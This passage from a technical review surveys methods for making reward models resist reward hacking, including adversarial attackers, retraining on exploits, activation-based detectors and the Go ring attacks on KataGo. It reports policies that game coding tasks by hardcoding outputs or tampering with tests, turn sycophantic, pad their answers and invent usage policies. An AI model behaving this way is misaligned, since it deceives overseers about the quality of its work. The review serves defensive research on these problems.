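Other experiments don't support a neat boundary at $k$ statements either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter forecaster on how events turned out, without any penalty for incoherence. It reports that violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell by 15% overall and by 75% for "A and B", but rose for negation, which involves fewer statements. Paleka and colleagues had earlier corrected a forecaster's answers by betting related answers against each other, which made the forecaster more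 consistent on the rules used for the correction, but not reliably on others.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts using three kinds of logical relation. On new questions, violations of those relations fell by 82% to 90%, and squared error fell by 9%. They measured no other relations, so the result is not evidence about unfamiliar patterns. The revising model also received the related questions and GPT-5.1's reasoning about them, so it had the same kind of help as a model that answers all of Andrews and Sarkar's questions at once.

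### From beliefs to preferences

The same idea applies to preferences. Andrews compares de Finetti's theorem with one by the economist Sydney Afriat, which states that purchases fit some utility function if and only if they contain no inconsistent loop of the kind the money pump index measures. Both tests use only the agent's own answers, so they don't require knowing the right ones. Passing either test shows little about whether the agent's beliefs are accurate or its preferences are good. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% can be coherent, and so can a shopper who consistently prefers bad products.

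Loss is harder to measure for a pairwise judge than for probabilities or grocery purchases. A probability is already a price for a bet that pays 1, and grocery data include prices, but a judge's preference for A over B doesn't show how much money the difference is worth. Researchers can count the cycles in the judge's verdicts, but they can't calculate the loss from a cycle without assuming an exchange rate between answers and money.

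Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one, measured by squared distance, always lowers its total squared error, although one of the individual forecasts may get worse. Yuan and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which is incoherent because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both. The change lowers the total error from 0.41 to 0.405 if neither event happens, from 0.61 to 0.505 if only the first happens, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if both happen. Repairing preferences carries no similar guarantee. If a judge's verdicts on three answers form a cycle, reversing any one of them removes the cycle, but if the developers agreed with that verdict, the repaired judge is further from what they wanted.

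A money pump index over texts would always be zero for a reward model, because its scores can't form a loop. The closest match among the tests of belief is the bettor who exploits a model's different answers in two formats. If the model gives a claim 70% probability in one format and 50% in the other, the bettor buys at the low price, sells at the high one, and makes 0.10 per unit staked. The nearest consistent answer is 60%, which is 0.10 from both. Likewise, when a reward model gives two wordings of one outcome different scores, half the gap is its distance from the nearest score that ignores wording. An agent would lose money from this gap only if it were open to the redescription pump.

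### What a failed search proves

If a limited bettor or an attacker on a reward model finds a fault, the fault is real, but if either finds nothing, a different search might still find one. For example, adding events to Andrews and Sarkar's set can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it. Similarly, random samples from a reward model did not reveal the gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues later found by training an attacker.

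A weak search is sometimes enough. In the grocery data, an average over loops of up to four purchases was 6.10%, close to Kader's estimate of 6.07% for loops of every length. But to know that the weaker search was enough, one needs either the stronger search or a good reason to expect only short loops.

For a fixed set of answers, the bettor's calculation covers every possible combination of bets, so a profit of zero proves that those answers are coherent. An attacker on a reward model has far too many possible texts to search them all, so a failed attack may mean that no exploit exists or that the attacker missed one well within the attack's limits.

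A bettor that has to find its own bets loses this advantage. Dragonevskiy trained a small network to divide its stakes between four genuine opportunities and four decoys, whose statements only appeared related. The network saw prices and surface features such as negation words, but not which bets were valid. It learned to put 75% of its stakes on the genuine opportunities, up from about half, and training against it worked about as well as training against the exact calculation. Still, if such a bettor makes no profit, the model's answers may be coherent, or the bettor may have bet on the wrong statements.

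## Training reward models on the exploits found against them

Developers can use the exploits found by a search as training data. They can label the high-scoring bad answers as bad, add them to the comparisons and retrain the reward model, which is the basic idea of adversarial training. However, someone has to confirm that the answers really are bad, and a search can find thousands of them.

Bukharin and colleagues trace the idea to Amodei and colleagues, who proposed in 2016 to search for cases where a reward model and human annotators disagree. Amodei and colleagues didn't build such a system, and paying people to check every case it found would be expensive. Kirchner and colleagues avoided that cost in 2024 with *prover-verifier games*, in which one model learns to give answers that another model can check. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes that the checking model learns from ground-truth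 labels. The method therefore suits school mathematics problems, where a program can confirm the answer, better than essays or advice, for which no such program exists.

### An attacker and a second reward model

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, gets its labels from a second reward model. An attacking policy learns to write answers that the target model scores highly and the second model scores very low. Let $r_1$ be the target's score and $r_2$ the second model's, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each prompt $x$, let $T(x)$ be the target's average score for the starting policy's answers. The attacker's reward is

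$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x),\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ ensures that an answer below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it, so the attacker has to fool the target before it can benefit from a low $r_2$.

The weight $\lambda$ has to be well above 1, and Bukharin and colleagues tried 8, 10 and 12. With $\lambda=1$, the attacker would get a reward of 4 both for an answer that the two models score 5 and 1 and for an answer that they score 1 and −3. But both models rate the first answer above average, so it is probably good. With $\lambda=10$, the reward is −5 for the first answer and 31 for the second.

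A filter then keeps only the answers that beat $T(x)$ and have a value of $r_1-\lambda r_2$ more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers.

The target and a trusted standard can rank two similar answers in opposite orders by chance, which would count as a successful attack. In simulations that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the trusted standard, the researchers therefore applied a stricter test, which required the target to score the attack above average and the trusted model to score it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. On the training prompts, 93% of attacks passed this test. The share fell to 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights, and zero without the threshold.

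### Three models with three weaknesses

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the top reward models on RewardBench and had four people judge 50 attacks on each, without telling them which method had produced which answer. Two language models also judged a larger set.

| Target | Weakness found | Success by human judgement | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Answers that repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
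| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Answers without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Human judges found that swapping words for synonyms succeeded at most 20% of the time, and that training a policy far past its best point succeeded at most 24% of the time. The overtrained policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The 24% success rate based on Llama 405B's judgements probably understates how well the attack worked on the 70-billion-parameter model, because exploits can fool language-model judges too. Position bias would also have lowered each judge's figure, because the judge had to prefer the same answer in both orders.

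Attacks on one model seldom worked on another, with weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This seems to favour the view that exploits come from accidents of individual training runs rather than spurious features in shared data. But the method partly accounts for the result. When the 340-billion-parameter model was the target, the 70-billion-parameter model served as the second reward model, $r_2$, so the attacker earned more reward for answers that the smaller model scored low. The lack of transfer in the other direction is better evidence, because the attack on the smaller model used an in-house reward model as $r_2$.

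### Retraining on the finds

Each exploit becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair. The preferred response is an ordinary answer to the same prompt, one that the attacked reward model scores above average. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model, added the exploits they found and trained again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked.

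The tests used reward models with 8 billion parameters, not the three leading models. Policies trained against the repaired reward models stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones. In simulations, peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality didn't fall afterwards, which matters because developers often can't tell when to stop training.

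The improvement barely shows on RewardBench. Overall accuracy rose from 83.29% to 83.99%, with hard chat up about 3 points and ordinary chat down about 1. A developer comparing the two reward models on this score would have little reason to prefer the one that withstands far more policy training.

Using more than about 1,000 exploits made the final policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the exploits are too alike, so the reward model overfits to them. The method also takes 672 hours on A100 graphics processors, three times the 224 hours of ordinary training. Training the two attackers takes 384 of the extra 448 hours, and retraining the reward model takes the other 64.

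A simpler method, which needs no attacker, came fairly close to Adv-RM. It pairs a prompt's own answers with random answers to other prompts, which trains the reward model to score irrelevant answers lower. Policy training was still much more stable with Adv-RM, and developers could use both methods.

### When both reward models are wrong

Adv-RM assumes that an answer is bad if the target model scores it highly and the second model gives it a very low score. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in simulation, using a trusted score to measure quality. The correlation between quality and the gap between the two models was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among the attacker's answers. Only large gaps are therefore informative, which is a reason to use the gap to find exploits but not to penalise every disagreement during policy training.

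The assumption fails when both models share an error. Suppose a flattering answer is of average quality but both models score it 3. With $\lambda=10$, the attacker's reward is $3-30=-27$, so it learns to avoid flattery. Adv-RM therefore steers the attacker away from faults the models share. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, several judges gave high grades to answers that invented usage policies. This is an exploit of the same type, and it is arguably more dangerous than missing punctuation because a second evaluator doesn't catch it.

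No cleverer use of the scores can solve this, as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove. Write evaluator $j$'s score as true quality plus an error, $r_j=q+e_j$. For any quantity $h$,

$$r_j=(q+h)+(e_j-h).$$

The scores would be the same if the answer were better by $h$ and every evaluator's error were smaller by $h$. Only outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a program that checks the answer, can tell the two cases apart.

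More reward models help less than their number suggests. If their errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of the average of $J$ models has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big).$$

With $\rho=0.5$, a second model cuts the variance to 75% of its original value, but a hundred models cut it only to 50.5%. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the tests measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors that all four share.

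Adv-RM can also label a good answer as bad if the target reward model rightly scores it high but the second reward model wrongly scores it low. People didn't confirm 17% to 21% of the attacks on the two Nemotron models, counting cases where they saw no difference in quality. A similar share of the training pairs could have doubtful labels.

### Steering generation towards the model's own failures

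REFORM, the method in Pathmanathan and Huang's *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (2025), labels each text according to which policy wrote it, so it doesn't need a second reward model. A policy trained on human preferences should write mostly good answers, and one trained on the same preferences reversed should write mostly bad ones.

To find bad answers that score too highly, REFORM generates text with the reversed policy $\pi^-$. At each step it takes the $k$ most likely next tokens and picks the token $v$ that maximises

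$$r(x,y_{<i}v)+\alpha\log\pi^-(v\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far. The first term pulls the text towards a high score, and the second keeps it fluent. To find good answers that score too low, REFORM uses the ordinary policy and steers towards low scores. In both cases the reward model has to score unfinished answers, which it never saw in training, though earlier work found that this is good enough in practice.

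This search takes little compute because it doesn't require training an attacker for each new version of the reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang apply it to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, the ones the model ranks correctly by the widest margin. Earlier research had suggested that such pairs influence a reward model the most. Pathmanathan and Huang keep only the new answers that reverse a ranking, add them to the training data and retrain the model.

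They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two datasets of safety comparisons. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than the originals when someone padded an answer, repeated its harmful phrases or misspelled its harmful words. Capitalising harmful words did slightly more damage than before. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these falls amount to about three and nine pairs and could easily be chance. With Gemini as the judge, policies trained against the retrained models were about as good as before or slightly less harmful.

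REFORM's labels can be doubtful too. In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The preferred answer in the data suggests glitter or confetti, and the rejected one suggests dirt, cat litter and crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction. REFORM's search produced a rambling, misspelled refusal that scored −3.56, while the rejected answer scored 0.73. The method treats this low score as a failure because the refusal came from the policy that is meant to write good answers. The refusal is safer, but someone planning a harmless prank might also rank it last.

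The two methods can even have opposite effects on how a reward model scores garbled text. Adv-RM's pairs train the model to score it lower, while this pair would train it to prefer a garbled refusal to a readable answer in some cases. A reward model could learn both if it weighed content above presentation, but it could also become less sensitive to garbling. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim robustness to every kind of change, and they suggest having people label the examples found when the budget allows.

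### Penalising edits that raise the score

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, observe that Bukharin and colleagues never tested their repaired models against standard attacks. Their own training needs very little judgement about quality. It takes a response $y$, damages it to get $y'$, and adds a penalty proportional to

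$$\max\big(0,\;r(x,y')-r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

The damage might be a few typos, some token swaps chosen to raise the score, or an unrelated sentence in the middle. The penalty relies only on the assumption that such damage shouldn't make a response better. It allows the score to fall, so a reward model can still give careless writing a lower score. The paraphrase penalty of Wu and colleagues instead pushes two wordings of a response towards equal scores.

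To test the result, Tamber and colleagues edited rejected responses for up to 512 steps, trying 256 candidates at each step and stopping once the edited response outscored the preferred one. In a separate test, they inserted random sentences into preferred responses and counted how often the score rose. The table gives the success rate of each attack.

| Training | Typing errors and shuffled words | Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
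|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| On typing errors | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| On guided token swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| On inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| On paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined, without paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The combined training also included small shifts to the numerical representation of each token. It raised the average number of steps for attacks using plausible word swaps from 49 to 83, but nearly all of them still succeeded. Some of those successes may not be errors by the reward model, because the test assumes that a rejected response is still worse after dozens of plausible replacements, when it can by then make a different and perhaps better point.

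Training against the combined reward models improved policies modestly. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, these policies won about 46% of comparisons with policies trained against an ordinary reward model and lost 39% to 43%. They also drifted less from the starting model.

### Retraining on what a policy actually exploited

All these methods search for exploits before policy training begins, so they may repair faults that no policy would have reached. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, started from a policy's real behaviour. They trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for clinical counselling against a reward model that had learned from psychologists' preferences. Its score kept rising while its results on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of its replies opened with "Okay",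 up from almost none. (A policy that they trained to write stories ended up using the word "galactic" in nearly all of them.)

They then built about 15,000 comparisons from training outputs, each with a rejected reply that showed at least one of the listed habits, and added them to the original 30,000. The retrained reward model was no more accurate on its test set (78.6% against 78.5%). When a new policy was trained against it, benchmark scores again rose and then fell, and most of the habits the policy exploited were new.

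The choice of preferred replies may partly explain this. Each had to show none of the listed habits and score in the top quarter under the old reward model. An unlisted habit that the old model overrated could therefore appear among the preferred replies, and retraining would then reinforce it. Adv-RM also uses the old model's scores to choose preferred answers, but it takes those answers from the starting policy, which hasn't yet learned any exploits.

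Baldo and colleagues got better results by leaving the reward model unchanged and correcting its score during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs and can write a penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to score highly. A smaller model checks every output against the current list of penalties, and each habit it finds lowers the score by 0.5 points. The final counselling policy scored 3.80 on the benchmark, compared with 3.37 without penalties. This method can't stop a habit before it appears, and it depends on the large language model recognising the habit as a fault.

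### Training the policy and the reward model together

Another option is to keep updating the reward model while the policy trains. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics, with a reward model that is given the reference answer. It also uses a rule-based checker. The solutions the checker accepted were correct 96% of the time, but it accepted only 63% of correct solutions, mostly because it couldn't parse unusual formats. At each step, the method picks one of the policy's solutions that the checker accepts, has a language model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer, and trains the reward model to prefer the original.

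The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests for a policy based on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters.

| Source of reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated during training | 42.7% |

A Qwen policy did even worse with the fixed reward model. Its rewards jumped almost to the maximum, while its accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 74% before training to 31% by the end.

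Updating the reward model prevented the collapse, but the result was only half a point better than using the checker alone. The method never trains on the exploits themselves, since its wrong solutions come from rewriting correct ones. It may have prevented the collapse by keeping the reward model accurate on the policy's current style, or by changing the scores before the policy could settle on an exploit.

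When no checker is available, some methods use a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the policy's outputs from human examples. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes several in which the discriminator replaces the checker entirely. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) adds a discriminator's estimate of realism to the reward of a policy that plays chords along with a musician. If the discriminator learns too fast, the policy gets no useful signal, and a reward that keeps changing can destabilise training. A discriminator also gives low scores to good outputs that are unlike the human examples. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* keeps the reward model frozen and trains an auditor to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations while an attacker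 searches for them.

Repeated retraining can also make the errors worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a loop in which people judge the policy's outputs, the reward model learns from those judgements, and the policy trains against the new scores. A policy that took account of its effect on the next reward model would not simply maximise the current score. If the reward model learns true quality $U$ by minimising squared error, their general formula reduces to

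$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-k(x,y)\,\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big),$$

where $k$ measures how strongly learning from this output would shift the policy's overall reward. On average $k$ is positive, so the correction tends to lower the value of overrated outputs. If the reward model overrates an answer by 2 and $k=0.5$, the answer is worth 1 less to such a policy than its current score.

Ordinary training omits this correction, so the policy learns to produce outputs that the current reward model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues show that retraining on these outputs can reinforce the errors, even when the judgements are accurate. In their experiments with small networks, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, presumably because such a model can't correct its scores for some outputs without making others less accurate. They approximate the correction with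 a penalty on the policy, which prevented the collapse in simulations and in training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

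## Whether such training yields coherent preferences or only removes known exploits

Developers usually check adversarial training by repeating the attack. If the attack now fails, they have removed some exploits. But the reward model may still rank every other text as it did before, so the failed attack alone does not show that the learned preferences have become more coherent.

### What would count as greater coherence

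Four results together would be good evidence that the training produced coherent preferences rather than only removing known exploits. The retrained evaluator should resist kinds of attack that were not in its training, give reworded answers the same ranking, make fewer cyclic choices if it is a pairwise judge, and stay as accurate as before on ordinary answers. Any one of these results could occur without coherent preferences.

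| Result | Fault it bears on | How an evaluator could get it without improving |
|---|---|---|
| Resists new kinds of attack | Error | The attacker gives up too early |
| Keeps its rankings under rewording | Dependence on wording | It gives every answer nearly the same score |
| Makes fewer cyclic choices | Cycles | It always picks the longer answer |
| Stays accurate on ordinary answers | Error | Training changed nothing |

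Accuracy on ordinary pairs belongs on the list, though it isn't itself a sign of coherence, because an evaluator that scores everything alike or always picks the longer answer would have low accuracy.

Resistance to new attacks is indirect evidence of coherence too. A reward model that consistently scores flattery higher is coherent, but any attacker can exploit it by flattering. Still, if resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks, training has probably changed the standard the model applies rather than only some of its scores.

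The failure of the original attack is much weaker evidence of coherent preferences, because an attacker that finds one weakness tends to keep using it. A reward model that has learned to mark down unpunctuated answers may still give high scores to the kind of gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. Sometimes training only stops the attacker's search method from finding weaknesses that are still there. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes image classifiers that adversarial training had made robust only in a tiny region around each input. Typical attacks on them failed, but images crafted to fool a different network still fooled them.

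### Protection against attacks left out of training

Tamber and colleagues tested each kind of training against other kinds of attack. Most of their attacks still succeeded within 512 steps, so the number of steps an attack needed is more informative than the success rate. The table gives the average number of steps for reward models, counting a failed attack as 512 steps.

| Training | Typing errors and shuffled words | Token swaps guided by gradients | Plausible word swaps |
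|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98 | 94 | 49 |
| On typing errors | 256 | 176 | 71 |
| On guided token swaps | 226 | 258 | 76 |
| On inserted sentences | 163 | 142 | 74 |
| On paraphrases | 128 | 118 | 61 |

Every kind of adversarial training slowed every attack in the table. Even training on inserted sentences, which leaves the original words unchanged, meant that attacks altering those words needed at least about 50% more steps. Average accuracy on two benchmarks of ordinary pairs stayed between 62.7% and 63.4%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training.

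The same methods generalised less well across attacks in rerankers, which reorder search results. Training a reranker on inserted sentences made attacks with typing errors slightly easier, and stronger training on typing errors coincided with more successful insertions.

Paraphrase training helped least against these attacks, although it had improved robustness to many unfamiliar alterations on reWordBench. The two results are compatible because reWordBench applies the same alterations to every model, whereas these attacks search for the edits that most raise a particular model's score.

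A reward model's accuracy may also be a poor guide to how well it withstands policy training. The strongest version of Tamber and colleagues' combined training produced a reward model that predicted held-out comparisons less accurately than the ordinary one. Yet policies trained on it won more often than they lost when compared with policies trained on the ordinary model.

### A detector that reads the reward model's activations

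In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate network to detect exploits. The reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, and its last layer computes the score from that list. The detector takes the same list as input and estimates the probability $A(x,y)$ that the response is genuine.

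An attacking policy meanwhile learns to fool both networks. Apart from a penalty for drift, its reward is

$$r(x,y)+0.5\,\ln A(x,y).$$

The attacker loses 0.05 if the detector's estimate is 0.9 and 1.15 if it is 0.1. The detector keeps training on the attacker's latest outputs and on a store of older exploits that had fooled it.

The detector also needs labels. Its genuine examples are the preferred responses from human comparisons, checked against a measure specific to the task. Some of the attacker's high-scoring outputs may be good, so Beigi and colleagues pick the exploits with the formula

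$$S=(1-C)\,G.$$

$G$ is how far the output scores above the preferred response, divided by how far the preferred response scores above the rejected one. $C$ compares the direction in activation space from the rejected response to the output with the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. It is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are unrelated. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the output 5, then $G=1$, and $S$ is 0.9 if $C=0.1$ but only 0.1 if $C=0.9$. The idea is that a good answer should beat the rejected one in roughly the same way as the preferred answer did.

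Beigi and colleagues then freeze the detector and train an ordinary policy on the score multiplied by $A^2$ or $A^3$. With $A^2$, a response that the detector rates 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one that it rates 0.21 keeps 4%. (This works only for positive scores, since shrinking a negative score towards zero would raise it. The zero of a Bradley-Terry scale is arbitrary, so someone has to choose it with care.)

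The experiments covered three kinds of exploit: sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), padding answers, and gaming coding tasks by hardcoding the expected outputs or tampering with the tests. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Code gaming | Passes held-out code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
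| No defence | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the attacker's exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Detector | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to faults that its two reward models share, which disagreement between them can't reveal. The comparison between retraining and the detector is more informative, because both used exploits from the same attacker. Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, while the detector checks outputs throughout training. I don't find this convincing, because the detector is also frozen during that training, and a retrained reward model also scores every output. The detector's advantage may come from its many rounds against a changing attacker, or from having a network of 25 to 50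 million parameters devoted to this task.

Either way, the reward model's own preferences haven't changed. It still gives the exploits their old scores, and only the combined score is different.

### Whether the score ignores what the model represents

Beigi and colleagues compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits, all of which the reward model had scored above 0.85.

| Measure | Genuine responses | Exploits |
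|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Detector, reading the activations | 0.89 | 0.21 |

One interpretation is that the reward model represents the right standard internally, but its scores don't follow that standard. This conflict within the model would be a good reason to call its preferences incoherent. The other is that the two groups of text differ in a way that a trained detector can find.

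The filter guaranteed near-equal scores, so they aren't evidence either way. The detector's success is not very surprising either. The score is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers, so responses can differ in 4,095 independent directions without changing it. GPT-4 could also partly separate the groups from the text alone, so activations that summarise the text should carry some of the same information.

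The two groups also came from different sources, the genuine responses from the human preference data and the exploits from the attacker. A detector could therefore do well by recognising the attacker's style. Style can't fully explain the detector's performance, though, because using it in training reduced code gaming and raised the pass rate on held-out tests.

A better test is whether the standard that the model applies to ordinary answers also separates exploits from genuine responses. Beigi and colleagues ran a similar test, using only the direction from the rejected to the preferred response to detect exploits. This direction ranked a genuine response above an exploit 64% of the time, compared with 82% for the full detector and 50% for guessing. On examples chosen because the direction was misleading, its success rate fell to 43%, while the full detector's fell only to 79%.

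Beigi and colleagues ran this test to show that their detector doesn't just copy the preference direction. But the result also weakens the claim that the model holds the right standard internally, because the direction that best represents its ordinary preferences detects exploits poorly. Detectors with only 5 to 10 million parameters also did worse, so much of the ability to detect exploits seems to come from the detector.

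*HARVE* (2026) offers evidence about what the score depends on. The method finds directions in the activations that distinguish exploits from good answers, then removes the part of the last layer's weights along them. Suppose the score is quality plus 0.8 times a feature typical of exploits. A good answer with quality 2 and none of the feature scores 2, and an exploit with quality 0.5 and 3 units of the feature scores 2.9. Removing the feature's weight leaves the good answer at 2 and lowers the exploit to 0.5.

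Across eight reward models, this edit improved resistance to exploits and preserved general ability without any retraining. Removing the weight of those features would have changed nothing if the score had ignored them, so the improvement suggests that they had been raising the exploits' scores. This looks more like a bad learned value than a good standard that the score doesn't reflect.

### Which exploits the detector recognised

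Beigi and colleagues also trained detectors on one kind of exploit and used them against the others. The undefended policy's figures in these runs differ slightly from those above.

| Detector trained on | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
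| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Detectors transferred well between sycophancy and length exploits. A detector trained on one kind ranked genuine responses above exploits of the other kind 75% to 77% of the time, close to its rate on the kind it was trained on. When code gaming was involved, the figure fell to between 55% and 62%, not much better than guessing.

Code gaming still fell by 10 to 13 percentage points with a detector trained on another exploit, but this may have little to do with the detector recognising code gaming. A detector that lowers rewards more or less at random also weakens the model's incentive to change. On Llama 2, an ordinary drift penalty reduced code gaming by about the same amount, from 60.8% to 47.9%.

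The tendency to exploit faults transferred to other areas more readily than the defence did. Training an attacker on code gaming alone raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Repairing a reward model's fault in one area could therefore still leave a policy that has learned to look for faults in others.

### What happened in Go

Go programs provide a longer record of attack and defence. They too rely on a learned evaluator, a network that estimates who will win from a position, and the rules of the game determine whether its estimate is correct. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source program, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker. The attacker got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. Researchers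 call this a cyclic attack, a term unrelated to cyclic preferences.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

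The practice positions worked perfectly against the original attacker, which never won again. After further training against the defended program, it won 92% of games. Other new attackers also succeeded, though often less well when the defender searched more positions before each move. (KataGo is superhuman from about 64.)

| Defence | New attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
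|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, 2024 | Uses a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Original attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker that causes KataGo to lose stones took 6% as much computing power to train as KataGo did, and the separately trained attacker took less than 5%.

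Most of the new attacks still used rings. They differed in the size of the ring or the stones inside it, and people find all of them about equally easy to defend against. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that an enormous number of such positions exist but rarely arise when the program plays itself. Each attacker finds and exploits one or two weaknesses more or less by chance, leaving the others undiscovered.

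The stone-giving trick has a different cause. It depends on a rule against repeating an earlier position, which hardly ever affects the right move. The developer found that the network's predictions for these positions were the same under different versions of the rule. The network had learned to ignore a difference that almost never matters, so it also ignored it in the positions where it matters. A reward model could make the same mistake if training taught it to treat all similar wordings as equivalent.

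Later work hasn't settled whether a better network would solve the problem. In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed transformer and convolutional layers, which cut the existing attacker's success rate from 70% to 24% in 720 games. They didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, so the result can't be compared with the wins in the table. KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026. Its announcements describe them as stronger and more efficient but give no results against ring attacks.

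### General improvement or patching

The *patching hypothesis* is that adversarial training lowers an evaluator's scores for the exploits it was trained on, and for close variants, but leaves other faults in place. The alternative is that each round also removes many faults that nobody has found.

A new attacker's success doesn't show whether training produced coherent preferences or only removed known exploits. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 separate weaknesses and an attacker finds one per round. If training removes only the weakness found, 991 remain after nine rounds. If each round also removes 30% of the other remaining weaknesses, about 38 remain. An attacker who needs only one weakness can still succeed in either case, but should find the search much harder in the second.

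By that measure, the Go results are mixed. The defended program had been through nine rounds of training, but when it searched 256 positions per move, the separately trained attacker learned to beat it sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended program. When it searched 4,096 positions, the new attacker's win rate stalled at 4%, whereas the original attacker had reached 97% against the undefended program. The training gave some general protection, but only in combination with deeper search.

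For reward models, the best evidence of general improvement is that Tamber and colleagues' training slowed attacks it hadn't included. The carry-over between sycophancy and length also suggests general improvement. Bukharin and colleagues also trained new attackers against their repaired models, and after two rounds they no longer succeeded. That is better evidence than the failure of a fixed attack, but every attacker had the same design, and two rounds is not many. In Go, a program that had been through nine rounds was still vulnerable to the next attacker trained in the same way.

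Other evidence fits the view that such training only removes known exploits. Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model on habits that a policy had exploited, and the next policy exploited mostly new ones. The weak carry-over to code gaming also fits this view, as does the wider history of defences in machine learning. *Position* (2025), a paper on provable defences, describes a cycle in which each defence counters a specific attack and then fails against another.

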